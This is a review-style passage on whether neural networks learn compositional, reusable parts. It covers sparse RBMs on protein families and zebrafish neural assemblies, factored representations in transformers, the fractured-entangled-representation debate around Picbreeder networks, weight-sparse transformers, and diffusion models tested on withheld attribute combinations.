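The same study describes how to generate especially probable sequences by adding a second copy of the RBM's hidden layer, with the same weights, and doubling the fields on the visible units. Each copy contributes a factor of P(v), so the probability of a sequence becomes proportional to P(v)². A sequence that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Some of the resulting sequences folded more reliably than any in the training data.

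The probability of folding shows whether a design works as a whole, but testing whether fixing a hidden unit changed only the intended property would require measuring the other properties too.

### Do the parts come from the data or the penalty?

Without a sparsity penalty, RBMs trained on the simulated proteins had an intricate representation, so one could object that the parts come from the method. The penalty that Tubiana and colleagues used is

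(λ² / 2Nq) · Σⱼ (Σᵢ,ᵥ |wᵢⱼ(v)|)²

where N is the number of sites, q is the number of possible symbols per site and λ² sets the strength. The inner sum is the total weight of one hidden unit. As in the digit experiments, the pressure grows with this total, which keeps the units similar to each other.

Tubiana and colleagues reply that the penalty reduces the likelihood more for some datasets than for others. They argue that if an RBM with sparse weights fits the data almost as well as one with dense weights, the data are intrinsically compositional.

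A small example shows what this comparison measures. Images of 20 pixels are divided into four blocks of five, and an RBM has four hidden units, each connected to one block. If each block is independently black or white with equal probability, there are 16 possible images, and the RBM can give each its correct probability of 1/16. Sparse weights then don't reduce the average log-probability of the data. If the whole image is always either black or white, the best the RBM can do is still to give each of the 16 images a probability of 1/16, although the correct probability is 1/2 for two of them and zero for the rest. The average log-probability is then too low by log 8, or about 2.1. Three more hidden units that link pixels in different blocks could remove most of this loss, so the effect of sparse weights also depends on the size of the hidden layer.

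For the simulated proteins, a stronger penalty lowered the likelihood of the training sequences. The likelihood of the test sequences fell only slightly at first, then dropped sharply when the hidden units had too few weights left to represent all the important interactions. Tubiana and colleagues used an RBM with a penalty just below the level that caused this drop, so its weights were sparse and it still fit the data well.

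Their argument would be more convincing with a comparable curve for data that cluster around prototypes. They plot the cost only for proteins, so it is hard to know how small a cost has to be to indicate compositional data.

Tubiana and colleagues also note that the sparsity penalty may lower the likelihood only slightly because many RBMs fit the test data about equally well, and the penalty selects one that is easy to interpret. In that case, the likelihood shows that sparse parts are enough to describe the data, but it does not rule out a dense description.

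For the WW domain, a family of natural proteins, Tubiana and colleagues obtained the highest test likelihood with λ² = 0.03, where most weights were still nonzero. They instead interpreted the features of an RBM with λ² = 0.25, which had much sparser weights and a slightly lower test likelihood.

The contacts are better evidence than the likelihood. A penalty can force a feature to use only two sites, but it contains no information about which sites touch. If the penalty alone produced the pairs, about four of the RBM's 49 two-site features would be contacts, instead of 47.

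### Features of natural protein families

A protein family is a group of proteins from different organisms that descend from the same ancestral protein. Researchers align their sequences so that corresponding sites are in the same column. Two sites that tend to change together during evolution may be in contact or contribute to the same function. Tubiana and colleagues trained RBMs on alignments of 20 families and compared the features the RBMs learned with known structures and earlier experiments.

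The Kunitz domain is a protein segment that blocks enzymes such as trypsin. The RBM had 100 hidden units and was trained on 8,062 sequences of 53 sites each. One hidden unit responds to whether a sequence has a bond between two cysteines at sites 11 and 35. Most sequences have this bond, but some, mainly from nematode worms, do not. Another hidden unit is strongly active in some of the sequences without the bond, and its weights describe charges at neighbouring sites that may stabilise the protein in place of the bond.

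A third hidden unit has its weights concentrated in the loop that binds to the enzyme. Its inputs are large and positive for several domains known to block trypsin, and negative or very small for domains known not to. Earlier experiments had shown that replacing the amino acid at site 12, where this unit has large weights, destroys the activity of one domain that blocks trypsin. Three other mutations in the loop turn an inactive domain into an inhibitor.

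Not every hidden unit in this RBM represents a part. To distinguish parts from prototypes, Tubiana and colleagues took the sequences that gave each unit the largest inputs and measured how much they differed from one another. For the unit that responds to the cysteine bond, the sequences differed about as much as random members of the family, so very different proteins share this feature. For another unit, the sequences were much more alike and belonged to a single protein, bikunin. This unit behaves more like a prototype, and its weights extend over much of the sequence.

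The WW domain allows a more detailed test because researchers have measured what many of its variants bind to. Biologists divide WW domains into four types by what they bind to. The inputs to two hidden units separate the sequences into three clusters, which correspond to type I, types II and III together, and type IV. Earlier studies had also found no clear boundary between types II and III, because many domains bind well to the partners of both.

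The weights also agree with the effects of single mutations, although the RBM had learned from sequences alone, without binding measurements. Type I domains give one of these hidden units a negative input. In the human protein YAP1, mutations at sites 21 and 26 weaken type I binding and make the input less negative. One mutation at site 24 strengthens this binding and makes the input more negative, while mutations at site 12 affect neither.

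Hsp70 is a much larger protein that helps other proteins fold. Tubiana and colleagues trained an RBM with 200 hidden units on 32,170 sequences with 675 sites. One feature connects two regions of the protein that touch only in one of its two main shapes. The feature is inactive in a subfamily that lacks the usual coupling between these regions, which suggests that it plays a role in the change of shape. Another feature might affect what the protein binds to. The researchers found nothing in the literature about this feature, so their interpretation is a prediction that an experiment could test.

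Tubiana and colleagues also designed proteins with combinations of features that do not occur in nature. Among Kunitz domains, only certain nematode sequences lack the cysteine bond, and only vertebrates have bikunin. The team generated sequences with both properties by fixing the two corresponding hidden units. Both the RBM and a different type of model trained on the same alignment gave these sequences probabilities similar to those of natural ones. Neither result shows that the proteins would fold or function, which the team notes must be tested experimentally.

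### What the referees questioned

eLife's *Decision letter* includes the referees' comments on the study and Tubiana and colleagues' replies. One referee was concerned that the first version covered only four well-studied proteins and that the RBMs might have overfitted. Tubiana and colleagues then added 16 families and used their RBMs to predict which sites are in contact.

The prediction compares a double mutation with two single ones. If a and a′ are two amino acids at site i, and b and b′ are two at site j, the interaction between the sites is

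log [ P(a, b) · P(a′, b′) / (P(a′, b) · P(a, b′)) ]

with all other sites unchanged. It is zero if the two sites contribute independently. For the invented weights at sites 3 and 26 above, it is 9 when a and b′ are positively charged and a′ and b are negatively charged. Averaging over the sequences and combining the results for all amino acids gives each pair of sites a score, and the pairs with the highest scores are the predicted contacts.

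The RBMs, with settings chosen by the same rule in every family, predicted contacts about as well as a standard method that models interactions between pairs of sites directly. This is good evidence that they had learned real relationships, but it does not validate their individual features. RBMs with quadratic hidden units, whose weights have no meaning on their own, predicted contacts almost as well. Stronger sparsity penalties made the predictions worse. The RBMs in this test also had a weaker penalty than those whose features Tubiana and colleagues presented for the 16 families, and six times as many hidden units.

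Another referee asked how they had chosen the features they discussed. They had picked them by hand, they replied, looking for large and sparse weights, inputs that divide the family into groups, variety, and agreement with the literature. The detailed results for the Kunitz domain cover five of 100 hidden units. Because agreement with earlier experiments was one of the selection criteria, these examples show that some features have a biological meaning, but not how many do. Interpreting a random sample of hidden units and then testing the interpretations on new mutations would give a fairer estimate.

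In response to the same referee, they retrained the WW model on half the sequences. The features they had discussed stayed largely the same, while those with small weights changed more. The main features are therefore unlikely to be accidents of the sample.

### Laboratory tests of proteins and RNA

According to a review by Di Sarra and colleagues, laboratory experiments have confirmed that some proteins generated by restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) are functional. Researchers found functional proteins more easily when they first used other computational methods to filter the designs for properties such as stability and solubility.

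RBMs can also design RNA. A riboswitch is a piece of RNA that regulates a gene by changing shape when it binds a particular small molecule. In *Designing molecular RNA switches with Restricted Boltzmann machines*, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Hardouin and colleagues (2025) used RBMs trained on natural sequences to design new versions of the aptamer, the part of the riboswitch that binds the molecule and changes shape. Designing an aptamer is harder than designing a molecule with a single stable shape, because the sequence has to allow two shapes and switch between them when the molecule binds.

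Researchers can detect such a switch by chemical probing, which measures how strongly each position of the RNA reacts with a reagent. They compare measurements made with and without the small molecule. *IPANEMAP Suite*, a program for analysing these measurements, illustrates the method on a natural riboswitch that binds the molecule SAM. When SAM is present, reactivity falls at the positions that touch it and at those involved in the change of shape.

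An RBM's scores can also be compared with measurements. Di Gioacchino, Procyk and colleagues (2022), in *Generative and interpretable machine learning for aptamer design and analysis*, studied short molecules that bind to thrombin, a protein involved in blood clotting. Researchers find such molecules by repeatedly selecting the best binders from a large pool. RBMs trained on the sequences from a single round of selection gave those sequences scores that were directly related to their fitness, as estimated from the experiment.

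These results support the RBMs as models of which sequences are likely to work. They provide less information about the parts, because an accurate model with an intricate representation could also produce working molecules. Testing a part would require changing a single hidden unit, predicting which property should change, and measuring it in the laboratory. Di Sarra and colleagues say that using hidden units to design proteins for a specific subfamily has not been fully explored.

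The features an RBM learns by itself may also not be the best ones for controlling a particular function. *Computational design of novel Cas9 PAM-interacting domains using evolution-based modelling* applies RBMs to the part of the gene-editing protein Cas9 that recognises a short DNA sequence next to its target. Training with information about the recognised DNA sequences made the RBM better at predicting what a protein recognises and at generating high-quality protein sequences.

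### Groups of neurons in zebrafish

RBMs can find neural assemblies, which are groups of neurons that tend to be active together. Each visible unit stands for one neuron, and each hidden unit may represent an assembly. The largest example in the review by Di Sarra and colleagues is a study by van der Plas and colleagues, who recorded spontaneous activity in the brains of zebrafish larvae. Their RBMs were in the compositional phase and contained about 200 assemblies.

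The assemblies were anatomically localised, and van der Plas and colleagues could relate them to known functions. As with protein contacts, the RBM found this spatial structure without being given positions, since it was trained only on neural activity. The evidence is less conclusive than for proteins, because nearby neurons often have similar activity for many reasons and no complete list of the true assemblies exists.

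An ordinary RBM treats every moment separately, so it cannot represent one assembly activating another. Later work used a version in which the hidden units at one moment depend on those at the moment before:

P(vₜ, hₜ | hₜ₋₁) ∝ exp( Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ,ₜ + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼvᵢ,ₜhⱼ,ₜ + Σⱼ hⱼ,ₜ(cⱼ + Σₖ w′ⱼₖhₖ,ₜ₋₁) )

The weights wᵢⱼ still determine which neurons belong to an assembly, and the new weights w′ⱼₖ determine how activity in assembly k affects assembly j at the next moment. Applied to recordings of the whole zebrafish brain, the model identified both the neurons in each assembly and how the assemblies influence each other over time.

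### An RBM trained on Bach

An RBM can learn a structured dataset without hidden units that match the parts people would expect. In *Encoding of musical structures in hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines*, Kobayashi and Watanabe (2025) trained an RBM with 2,048 binary hidden units on 56 pieces of keyboard music by Bach. They converted the scores to black-and-white images of 72 × 192 pixels, each covering two measures, with time on the horizontal axis and pitch on the vertical. Including versions shifted to other keys, the training set had 21,444 images.

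They looked for musical equivalents of the pen strokes that RBMs learn from handwritten digits. For each hidden unit j, they calculated how much the probability of each pixel i changes if this unit alone is switched on:

σ(bᵢ + wᵢⱼ) − σ(bᵢ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and bᵢ is the field on the pixel. Most hidden units produced scattered pitch patterns about as long as a sixteenth note. Kobayashi and Watanabe found no recognisable chords and hardly any typical melodic phrases.

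Musicians would recognise a piece shifted to a different key as the same piece, but the RBM's representation depended mainly on which pixels overlapped. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of active units, the average similarity between one piece and its own version shifted up by a semitone was 0.23, slightly lower than its similarity to the shifted version of a second piece, 0.25. The original images showed the same tendency, with similarities of 0.05 and 0.11 respectively.

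The RBM did contain some information about harmony. Kobayashi and Watanabe generated music by switching on the most probable pixels, one more at each step, and the music included E major and B major chords. Several hidden units may therefore encode a chord together. Without estimates of p and L, it is unclear whether this makes the representation intricate, or compositional with parts smaller than chords.

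Differences in training may partly explain the contrast with the proteins. Kobayashi and Watanabe used no sparsity penalty, and training on the simulated proteins without one also produced an intricate representation. They trained the RBM with a fast approximation that alternates between the layers only once. Ordinary sampling from the trained RBM produced noise or a few horizontal lines, even after 1,000 rounds, so the RBM may not have learned the distribution of the music well. They obtained similar results with other random seeds and hidden-layer sizes, but limit their conclusions to the conditions they tested.

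The network also needs many hidden units to represent chords. Each unit has separate weights for every pixel, so a unit that detects a C major chord on the first beat cannot detect the same chord on the second beat, or a D major chord. A major chord with its notes close together fits at 65 positions in the pitch range, and two measures contain eight beats, so major chords alone would require 520 hidden units, about a quarter of the total, even if they all lasted exactly one beat. Kobayashi and Watanabe suggest convolutional models, which apply the same weights at many positions. In such a model, a single set of weights could represent all 520 chords.

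## Controlled training: do networks find the parts by themselves?

Networks sometimes learn to represent parts under ordinary training, without a penalty that encourages it. Small transformers that learned to predict sequences from five hidden processes represented each process in separate directions of their activity space. However, networks trained to draw a symmetrical picture built its two halves separately, even though a much more orderly network for the same picture existed. These results can both be right, because the experiments differ in task, architecture and measurement. Researchers have begun to modify training so that networks form reusable parts more reliably.

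### Five hidden processes in one sequence

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated artificial sequences from five random processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. The researchers then replaced each combination of five symbols with a single token, numbered from 0 to 431 (3³ × 4² = 432 combinations). The numbering did not show which tokens had symbols in common, so a transformer trained to predict the next token could discover the five processes only from the statistics of the sequences.

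The symbols of each process depend on a hidden state. Three of the processes are hidden Markov models, which move at random between three states. The best possible prediction for such a process uses the probability of each state given all the tokens so far. If the row vector η contains these probabilities, observing token x changes it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one particular state to another and producing x, and 1 is a column of ones. The three probabilities add up to one, so two numbers describe them. The other two processes have a more general kind of hidden state, but two numbers are enough for each of them as well.

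A transformer could store this information in two ways. A joint representation stores the probability of each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of hidden states, which takes 242 dimensions. A factored representation stores two numbers for each process in separate directions, which takes only 10. If the processes are independent, the factored representation loses no information. For example, if one process has a probability of 0.8 of being in its first state and another has a probability of 0.3, the probability that both are in their first states is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

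Shai and colleagues could read the hidden states of all five processes from the trained transformer with linear regression. This would work with either a joint or a factored representation, because the probability of one state of one process is the sum of the joint probabilities that include it. To tell them apart, they used principal component analysis to count how many directions contain 95% of the variance in the transformer's activity. The theory predicts 135 directions for the joint representation and 10 for the factored one. The count was about 100 before training and settled at 11.

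The residual stream of this transformer had 120 dimensions, too few for a complete joint representation. Transformers with 480 dimensions behaved similarly, so lack of space does not explain the result.

### Testing whether the directions are separate

A low number of dimensions does not show that each process has its own dimensions. To find the directions used for one process, Shai and colleagues varied its symbols while keeping those of the other four fixed, then subtracted the average activity. They repeated this procedure for many settings of the other four and applied principal component analysis to the combined results.

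If the five sets of directions do not overlap, the number of dimensions needed for each process should add up to the number needed for all five together. Before training, the sum was far larger than the number needed together. After training, the sum was 14 and the number needed together was 12, so the sets were almost, but not completely, separate. For all ten pairs of processes, the overlap between the two main directions of one and the two main directions of the other also fell sharply.

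The separation starts before the first layer. The vectors that the trained transformer assigns to its 432 tokens vary in only about 12 directions, the number expected if each three-symbol process uses two directions and each four-symbol process uses three (3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12).

This factored representation differs from the compositional representations of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) because all five parts are present at every step, and each part is a plane in which the activity can take many positions. Shai and colleagues point out that this conflicts with an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that concepts would have orthogonal directions if there were enough dimensions. Within one plane, nearby positions correspond to similar predictions, so the lack of orthogonality carries information.

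### Factoring at a cost in prediction

The processes do not have to be independent for a factored representation to be exact. It is enough that the matrices for the whole system can be written as

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅⁽ˣ⁾

where ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. Joint probabilities that are products then remain products after each token. This allows one process to depend on the symbols of another. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a chain in which each process depended on all the earlier ones, and it again learned a factored representation.

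They then broke the condition by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. Suppose two processes have two equally likely states each, and an unreplaced token reveals both states. With ε = 0.2, a token that indicates the first state for both processes is right about each one with probability 0.9. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.81 that it is right about both, but the true probability is 0.85, because a replacement affects the information about both processes at once. A factored representation can't capture this correlation because it treats the processes as independent.

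At every noise level ε that Shai and colleagues tried, the activity first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise it later expanded and the predictions improved. They conclude that transformers have a bias towards factored representations, even when these make prediction worse.

Another possible explanation is that training picks up the strongest regularities first. Each process affects the tokens much more than the correlations introduced by noise do, and RBMs also learn the main directions of variation in their data first. A count based on 95% of the variance can also miss correlations that the transformer represents only weakly. The early factored stage is well documented, but it may not be specific to factoring.

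The results for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update an internal state, were less clear. Linear regression could recover all five processes from every network. In small networks of the simplest type, 10 directions accounted for 95% of the variance, as in the transformers. Larger ones spread the variance more gradually over many directions, and LSTMs, a more elaborate type, did so at smaller sizes. All of these networks still matched the factored prediction better than the joint one.

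### Two networks for the same skull

Kumar and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion by comparing an evolved Picbreeder network that draws a skull with one trained by gradient descent. Running either network on every pixel and recording the activity of one hidden unit gives an image called an activation map. Because pixel positions are the only inputs, the map shows everything the unit does.

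The evolved network had irregular wiring, with connections that skipped layers. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation by adding units that pass values on unchanged. The other network had the same layout and was trained by gradient descent for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels. Gradient descent could in principle have found the evolved solution, because this layout can represent it exactly.

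The evolved network has only 24 different activation maps, most of them symmetrical. The trained network's maps contain many fine, irregular patterns that cancel out before the output. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for images of a butterfly and an apple.

Kumar and colleagues also ran weight sweeps, changing one weight through a range of values and redrawing the picture each time. One weight of the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit. One weight of the evolved skull network makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves the rest of the face intact. In the trained apple network, weights that change the size of the apple also alter its stem. They chose the published examples to show both kinds of network at their best and released the complete set of sweeps.

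### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Based on these comparisons, Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network computes the same thing separately in different contexts, as the trained network does for the two halves of the skull. It is entangled if changing one thing also changes unrelated things. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each regularity and represents independent properties separately.

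Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. In their tests, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They argue that the improvement might come from separate mechanisms covering more cases, since the trained skull network also produces a perfect output. If so, correct answers cannot refute the hypothesis, and errors support it only weakly because they can have other causes. Testing it therefore requires examining the networks themselves.

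One theoretical argument for the hypothesis is that models with different internal representations can reach the same low prediction error. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues that later parts of a model can compensate for a fractured representation, much as rotating the weights of a quadratic RBM leaves its probabilities unchanged. The paper reports no experiments, and its argument explains why training can produce fractured representations but not why it would produce them more often than unfractured ones.

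### Objections to the skull comparison

Each of these networks draws a single picture. Kumar and colleagues argue that this picture is comparable to everything a language model can do, because every pixel is a separate input with its own correct answer. But the network never has to draw a second skull during training, so representing the two halves separately produces the correct pixels just as well as using one shared mechanism. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls, which might lead it to learn a shared representation of symmetry.

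The evolved network is also an unusual standard of comparison. Picbreeder users chose among 15 variations at a time, so a network whose mutations produced attractive variations had more chances to leave descendants. Weight sweeps resemble such mutations, so they test a property that selection had favoured in the evolved network, while the trained network was optimised only to match pixels. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between generations 20 and 36, long before they looked like a skull, and later generations built on that symmetry.

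The functions available to Picbreeder networks may also have helped the evolved network become orderly. Their units can apply functions such as the sine or the Gaussian, and a Gaussian of the horizontal position is already symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues also trained networks with only rectified linear units, and these were fractured too. The mixture of functions therefore did not cause the disorder in the trained networks, but the evolved network might still have needed it to become so orderly.

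Another objection is that the parts might lie in combinations of units. Kumar and colleagues therefore plotted the principal components of each layer, which looked slightly more orderly than the single units but far less orderly than the evolved network. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The evolved network's skull still changed in recognisable ways, while the trained network's skull became distorted. This makes it unlikely that the trained network has the same parts hidden by a simple rotation.

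It remains unclear whether the people, the evolutionary algorithm or the wiring made the difference. According to Kumar and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley had earlier used the same algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were much larger than the originals, which suggests that the algorithm alone is not enough.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models choose the images. Most weight changes in one of the resulting skull networks altered the picture smoothly and left it recognisable as a skull, but no weights corresponded neatly to features such as how open the mouth was. The result falls between those of the evolved and trained networks in the original comparison, although the two studies used different skulls.

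### The effect of wiring and depth

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the architecture contributes. The researchers kept the wiring of an evolved network, replaced its adjustable weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, many hidden units developed symmetrical activation maps, but the network never became as orderly as the original. Kumar and colleagues had found that training on the evolved skull network's original wiring got stuck in all three attempts.

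Do and colleagues also developed a pruning method for fully connected networks. It removes one unit from each pair in a layer whose activation maps are too similar, retrains the network and repeats. In one case, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its activation maps clearer and more symmetrical.

To measure the effect, they changed each nonzero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the fraction of weights for which it answered yes. With the same number of weights left, three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three Picbreeder images, while the new method scored at least 0.05, and higher with a better optimiser. The choice of connections therefore mattered as well as their number. But the score measures robustness rather than meaning, since a weight that has no effect on the picture also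 counts as a success.

The score depended strongly on depth. For each picture, it peaked at a particular number of layers and dropped quickly when Do and colleagues added or removed a few. They explain this by estimating what share of all the weight settings with a low error are compositional. For a picture that requires P basic operations and a network with L layers of W units, their upper limit for this share is

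W! / [(W − P)! · W^(P(L−1))]

With three operations and three layers, the upper limit on the share of compositional solutions is about 0.0007 for 10 units per layer and 0.0001 for 20. A larger network thus has many more ways to draw the picture without reusable parts. But for two layers, the formula approaches 1 as the network becomes wider, which contradicts the paper's claim that the share always shrinks. An upper limit also cannot show that compositional solutions are common at the best depth.

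Training on more than one picture did not solve the problem in their experiments. When one network was trained to draw three different objects, the clear features disappeared. Kumar and colleagues proposed a different experiment, using many skulls, which have more in common than different objects do.

### Why the two results can both hold

The transformer in the experiment benefits directly from factoring, because symbols from different processes occur in all combinations and representing each process separately takes 10 dimensions instead of 242. A network that draws a skull gains little from representing the skull's symmetry, because it has enough units to draw each half separately.

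The experiments also examine different properties. Shai and colleagues tested whether information about different variables occupies different directions, the opposite of entanglement, but they did not test for fracture. A transformer could use separate mechanisms in different contexts to update its estimate of one process and still store the result in the same two directions. The symmetry of the skull, by contrast, depends on reusing one mechanism in two places.

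Architecture may also explain the difference. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a sequence and has a residual stream, which the skull networks lack. Recurrent networks also reuse their weights at every step, but their factored structure was less distinct in some cases, so weight sharing alone is probably not the reason.

The studies also used different measures. Shai and colleagues knew the true processes and used them to look for the corresponding directions. Kumar and colleagues judged activation maps by eye and changed weights rather than activity. Weight sweeps on the transformers would make the results easier to compare. If changing a weight altered the predictions for one process and left those for the other four unchanged, the computation would be factored too, not only the stored information.

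### Rewarding compressible activity

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, looked for a way to obtain orderly representations without evolution. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also helped formulate the hypothesis about fractured representations. Their method adds a second network, called a unified factored organizer, which compresses the activity of the main network to as few as two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The main network minimises

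L = L_task + λL_aux

where L_task is its usual error, L_aux is the reconstruction error, and λ determines how much the reconstruction matters. Rescaling each unit's activity to a variance of 1 prevents the main network from reducing L_aux simply by making all activity small.

The organizer learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best. Otherwise, it would adapt to irregular patterns, and training would push the main network less to change them. One version of the organizer compresses a single unit's responses to many inputs, and the other compresses a whole layer's activity for one input.

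Some networks trained in this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had much more regular activation maps. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks in the published examples drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. A network can also have regular maps without having separate parts. One of these networks contained many nearly identical units, which are easy to compress but add nothing new.

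Sheppard and colleagues also trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97. On such tasks, networks often learn to solve new problems long after they can answer all the training problems correctly, which is known as grokking. With only weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, the median transformer took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems.

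The table gives the median number of steps when Sheppard and colleagues added an organizer. Attention weights determine how much information one position in the sequence takes from another.

| What the organizer compresses | Learns from the best-reconstructed activity | Learns from all activity | Random and never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
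| A layer's units on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 to 11,000 steps in the best case, although two of the eight runs failed. These figures exclude the extra computation for the organizer.

Some random organizers also sped up learning considerably, so part of the benefit probably comes from restricting the activity to a few dimensions. Selective training increased the benefit in every case. The results are good evidence that compressible activity helps a transformer generalise on this task. They are weaker evidence that the network learns separable parts, since a simpler representation without such parts could also speed up generalisation.

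### Transformers with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code with most weights set to zero. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, gradually reducing the number until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A unit with few connections cannot easily spread one concept over many other units. They also limited activations so that about a quarter were nonzero.

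They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and connections) that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activity. At the same level of accuracy, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task.

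One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one unit is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the current position.
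3. The sign of the copied value determines which mark the model predicts.

The circuit uses nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections in total, few enough for a person to examine them all.

Another circuit determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues used this description to predict that the model would make mistakes on long lists, which dilute the average. For example, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The prediction was correct, even though it concerned behaviour outside the original task, and ordinary transformers of similar ability also made mistakes on long nested lists.

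Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and interpreted their circuits by hand, which took about a day for each. Only some units in the quotation circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data. The average circuit size across all 20 tasks is more representative than these three examples, although a small circuit can still be hard to understand.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights. It covers a sparse transformer trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense language model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. One weight can still contribute differently to several circuits, so interpreting it in one context is not always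 enough.

Sparse weights make a model of a given size worse at predicting text. Adding more units while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both prediction and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training sparse models is also very inefficient, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

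They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse transformer together with maps that translate its activity into that of a dense transformer and back at every layer. The training rewards combinations that run some layers in one model and the rest in the other, so the sparse model has to follow the dense model's intermediate steps as well as its final predictions. The results are still preliminary.

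## Tests on unseen combinations in image generators

An image generator that represents its data as reusable parts should be able to generate combinations of those parts that never occurred in its training data. Researchers test this by training a model on some combinations of attributes and then requesting the ones they withheld. Diffusion models trained on simple synthetic images often generate these correctly, provided that the training data contain every attribute value and enough different combinations. They do much worse with values outside the training range. Researchers cannot tell from a correct image how the model produced it, so a few studies have also examined the model's internal workings.

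### Withholding combinations from a grid

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, carried out an early version of this test with drawings of single objects. There were two shapes, two colours and two sizes, which makes eight combinations. The training data contained four of them:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Large circle | trained | trained |
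| Small circle | trained | withheld |
| Large triangle | trained | withheld |
| Small triangle | withheld | withheld |

Every shape, colour and size occurs in the training data, so unfamiliar values cannot explain a failure. Three of the withheld objects differ from the nearest training object in one attribute, while the small blue triangle differs from every training object in at least two.

The model was a conditional diffusion model, which receives a description of the desired image along with the noise. Here the description was three binary digits. To judge the results, Okawa and colleagues trained one classifier for each attribute and multiplied the probabilities that the three classifiers gave to the correct values. Random guessing would give 0.5³, or 12.5%.

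The model learned to draw the training objects first. Its shapes and sizes were roughly right after about 4 passes through the data, but it drew most objects in red, the more common colour, until about the tenth pass. After about 20 passes, it could also draw the withheld objects that differ in one attribute. The small blue triangle appeared rather suddenly after about 40 passes.

Okawa and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. Suppose a combination requires n skills, and the model has a probability p of learning each one in any time step, independently of the others. If it never forgets a skill, the probability that it has learned all of them after t steps is

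P = [1 − (1 − p)ᵗ]ⁿ

With p = 0.05, the model has a 64% chance of having learned any given skill after 20 steps, but only a 26% chance of having learned all three. After 60 steps, the chances are 95% and 87%. The combination therefore lags behind its component skills and then catches up quickly. Part of the suddenness comes from how the model was evaluated, since the average of the three attribute accuracies rose much more smoothly than their product.

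In the experiment, the model learned to control colour last. But it could draw blue circles, which were in its training data, well before it could draw small blue triangles. If it had learned "blue" as a part that works with any shape and size, it should have become able to draw both at about the same time. The delay suggests that its control over colour depended at first on the other attributes.

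The choice of training combinations also matters. In another experiment, the four training objects were a large red circle, a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small blue triangle. The only small object was a triangle, and the model drew small triangles when the researchers requested small circles. Further training on large blue triangles did not correct the mistake, and further training on small circles made the model forget combinations it had already learned.

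### New combinations and new values

A model may fail on a withheld image because it cannot combine two familiar values or because one of the values is new. In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (2024), Liang, Liu and colleagues separated these possibilities using 32 × 32 pixel images, each with one vertical and one horizontal stripe. The model receives the stripes' coordinates, x and y. The researchers removed every training image in which either coordinate was between 13 and 19.

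When they requested an x inside this gap and a y outside it, the model placed the horizontal stripe correctly but not the vertical one. When only y was in the gap, it misplaced the horizontal stripe instead, and when both were in the gap, it usually misplaced both stripes. The model could use each coordinate independently of the other, but it could not fill in missing positions.

They then added images of single stripes at all positions, including the withheld region. The new model placed both stripes correctly throughout that region, although its training data had no images with two stripes there. A model trained only on single stripes drew one and left out the other. The models therefore needed training images of every value and some examples of how values combine.

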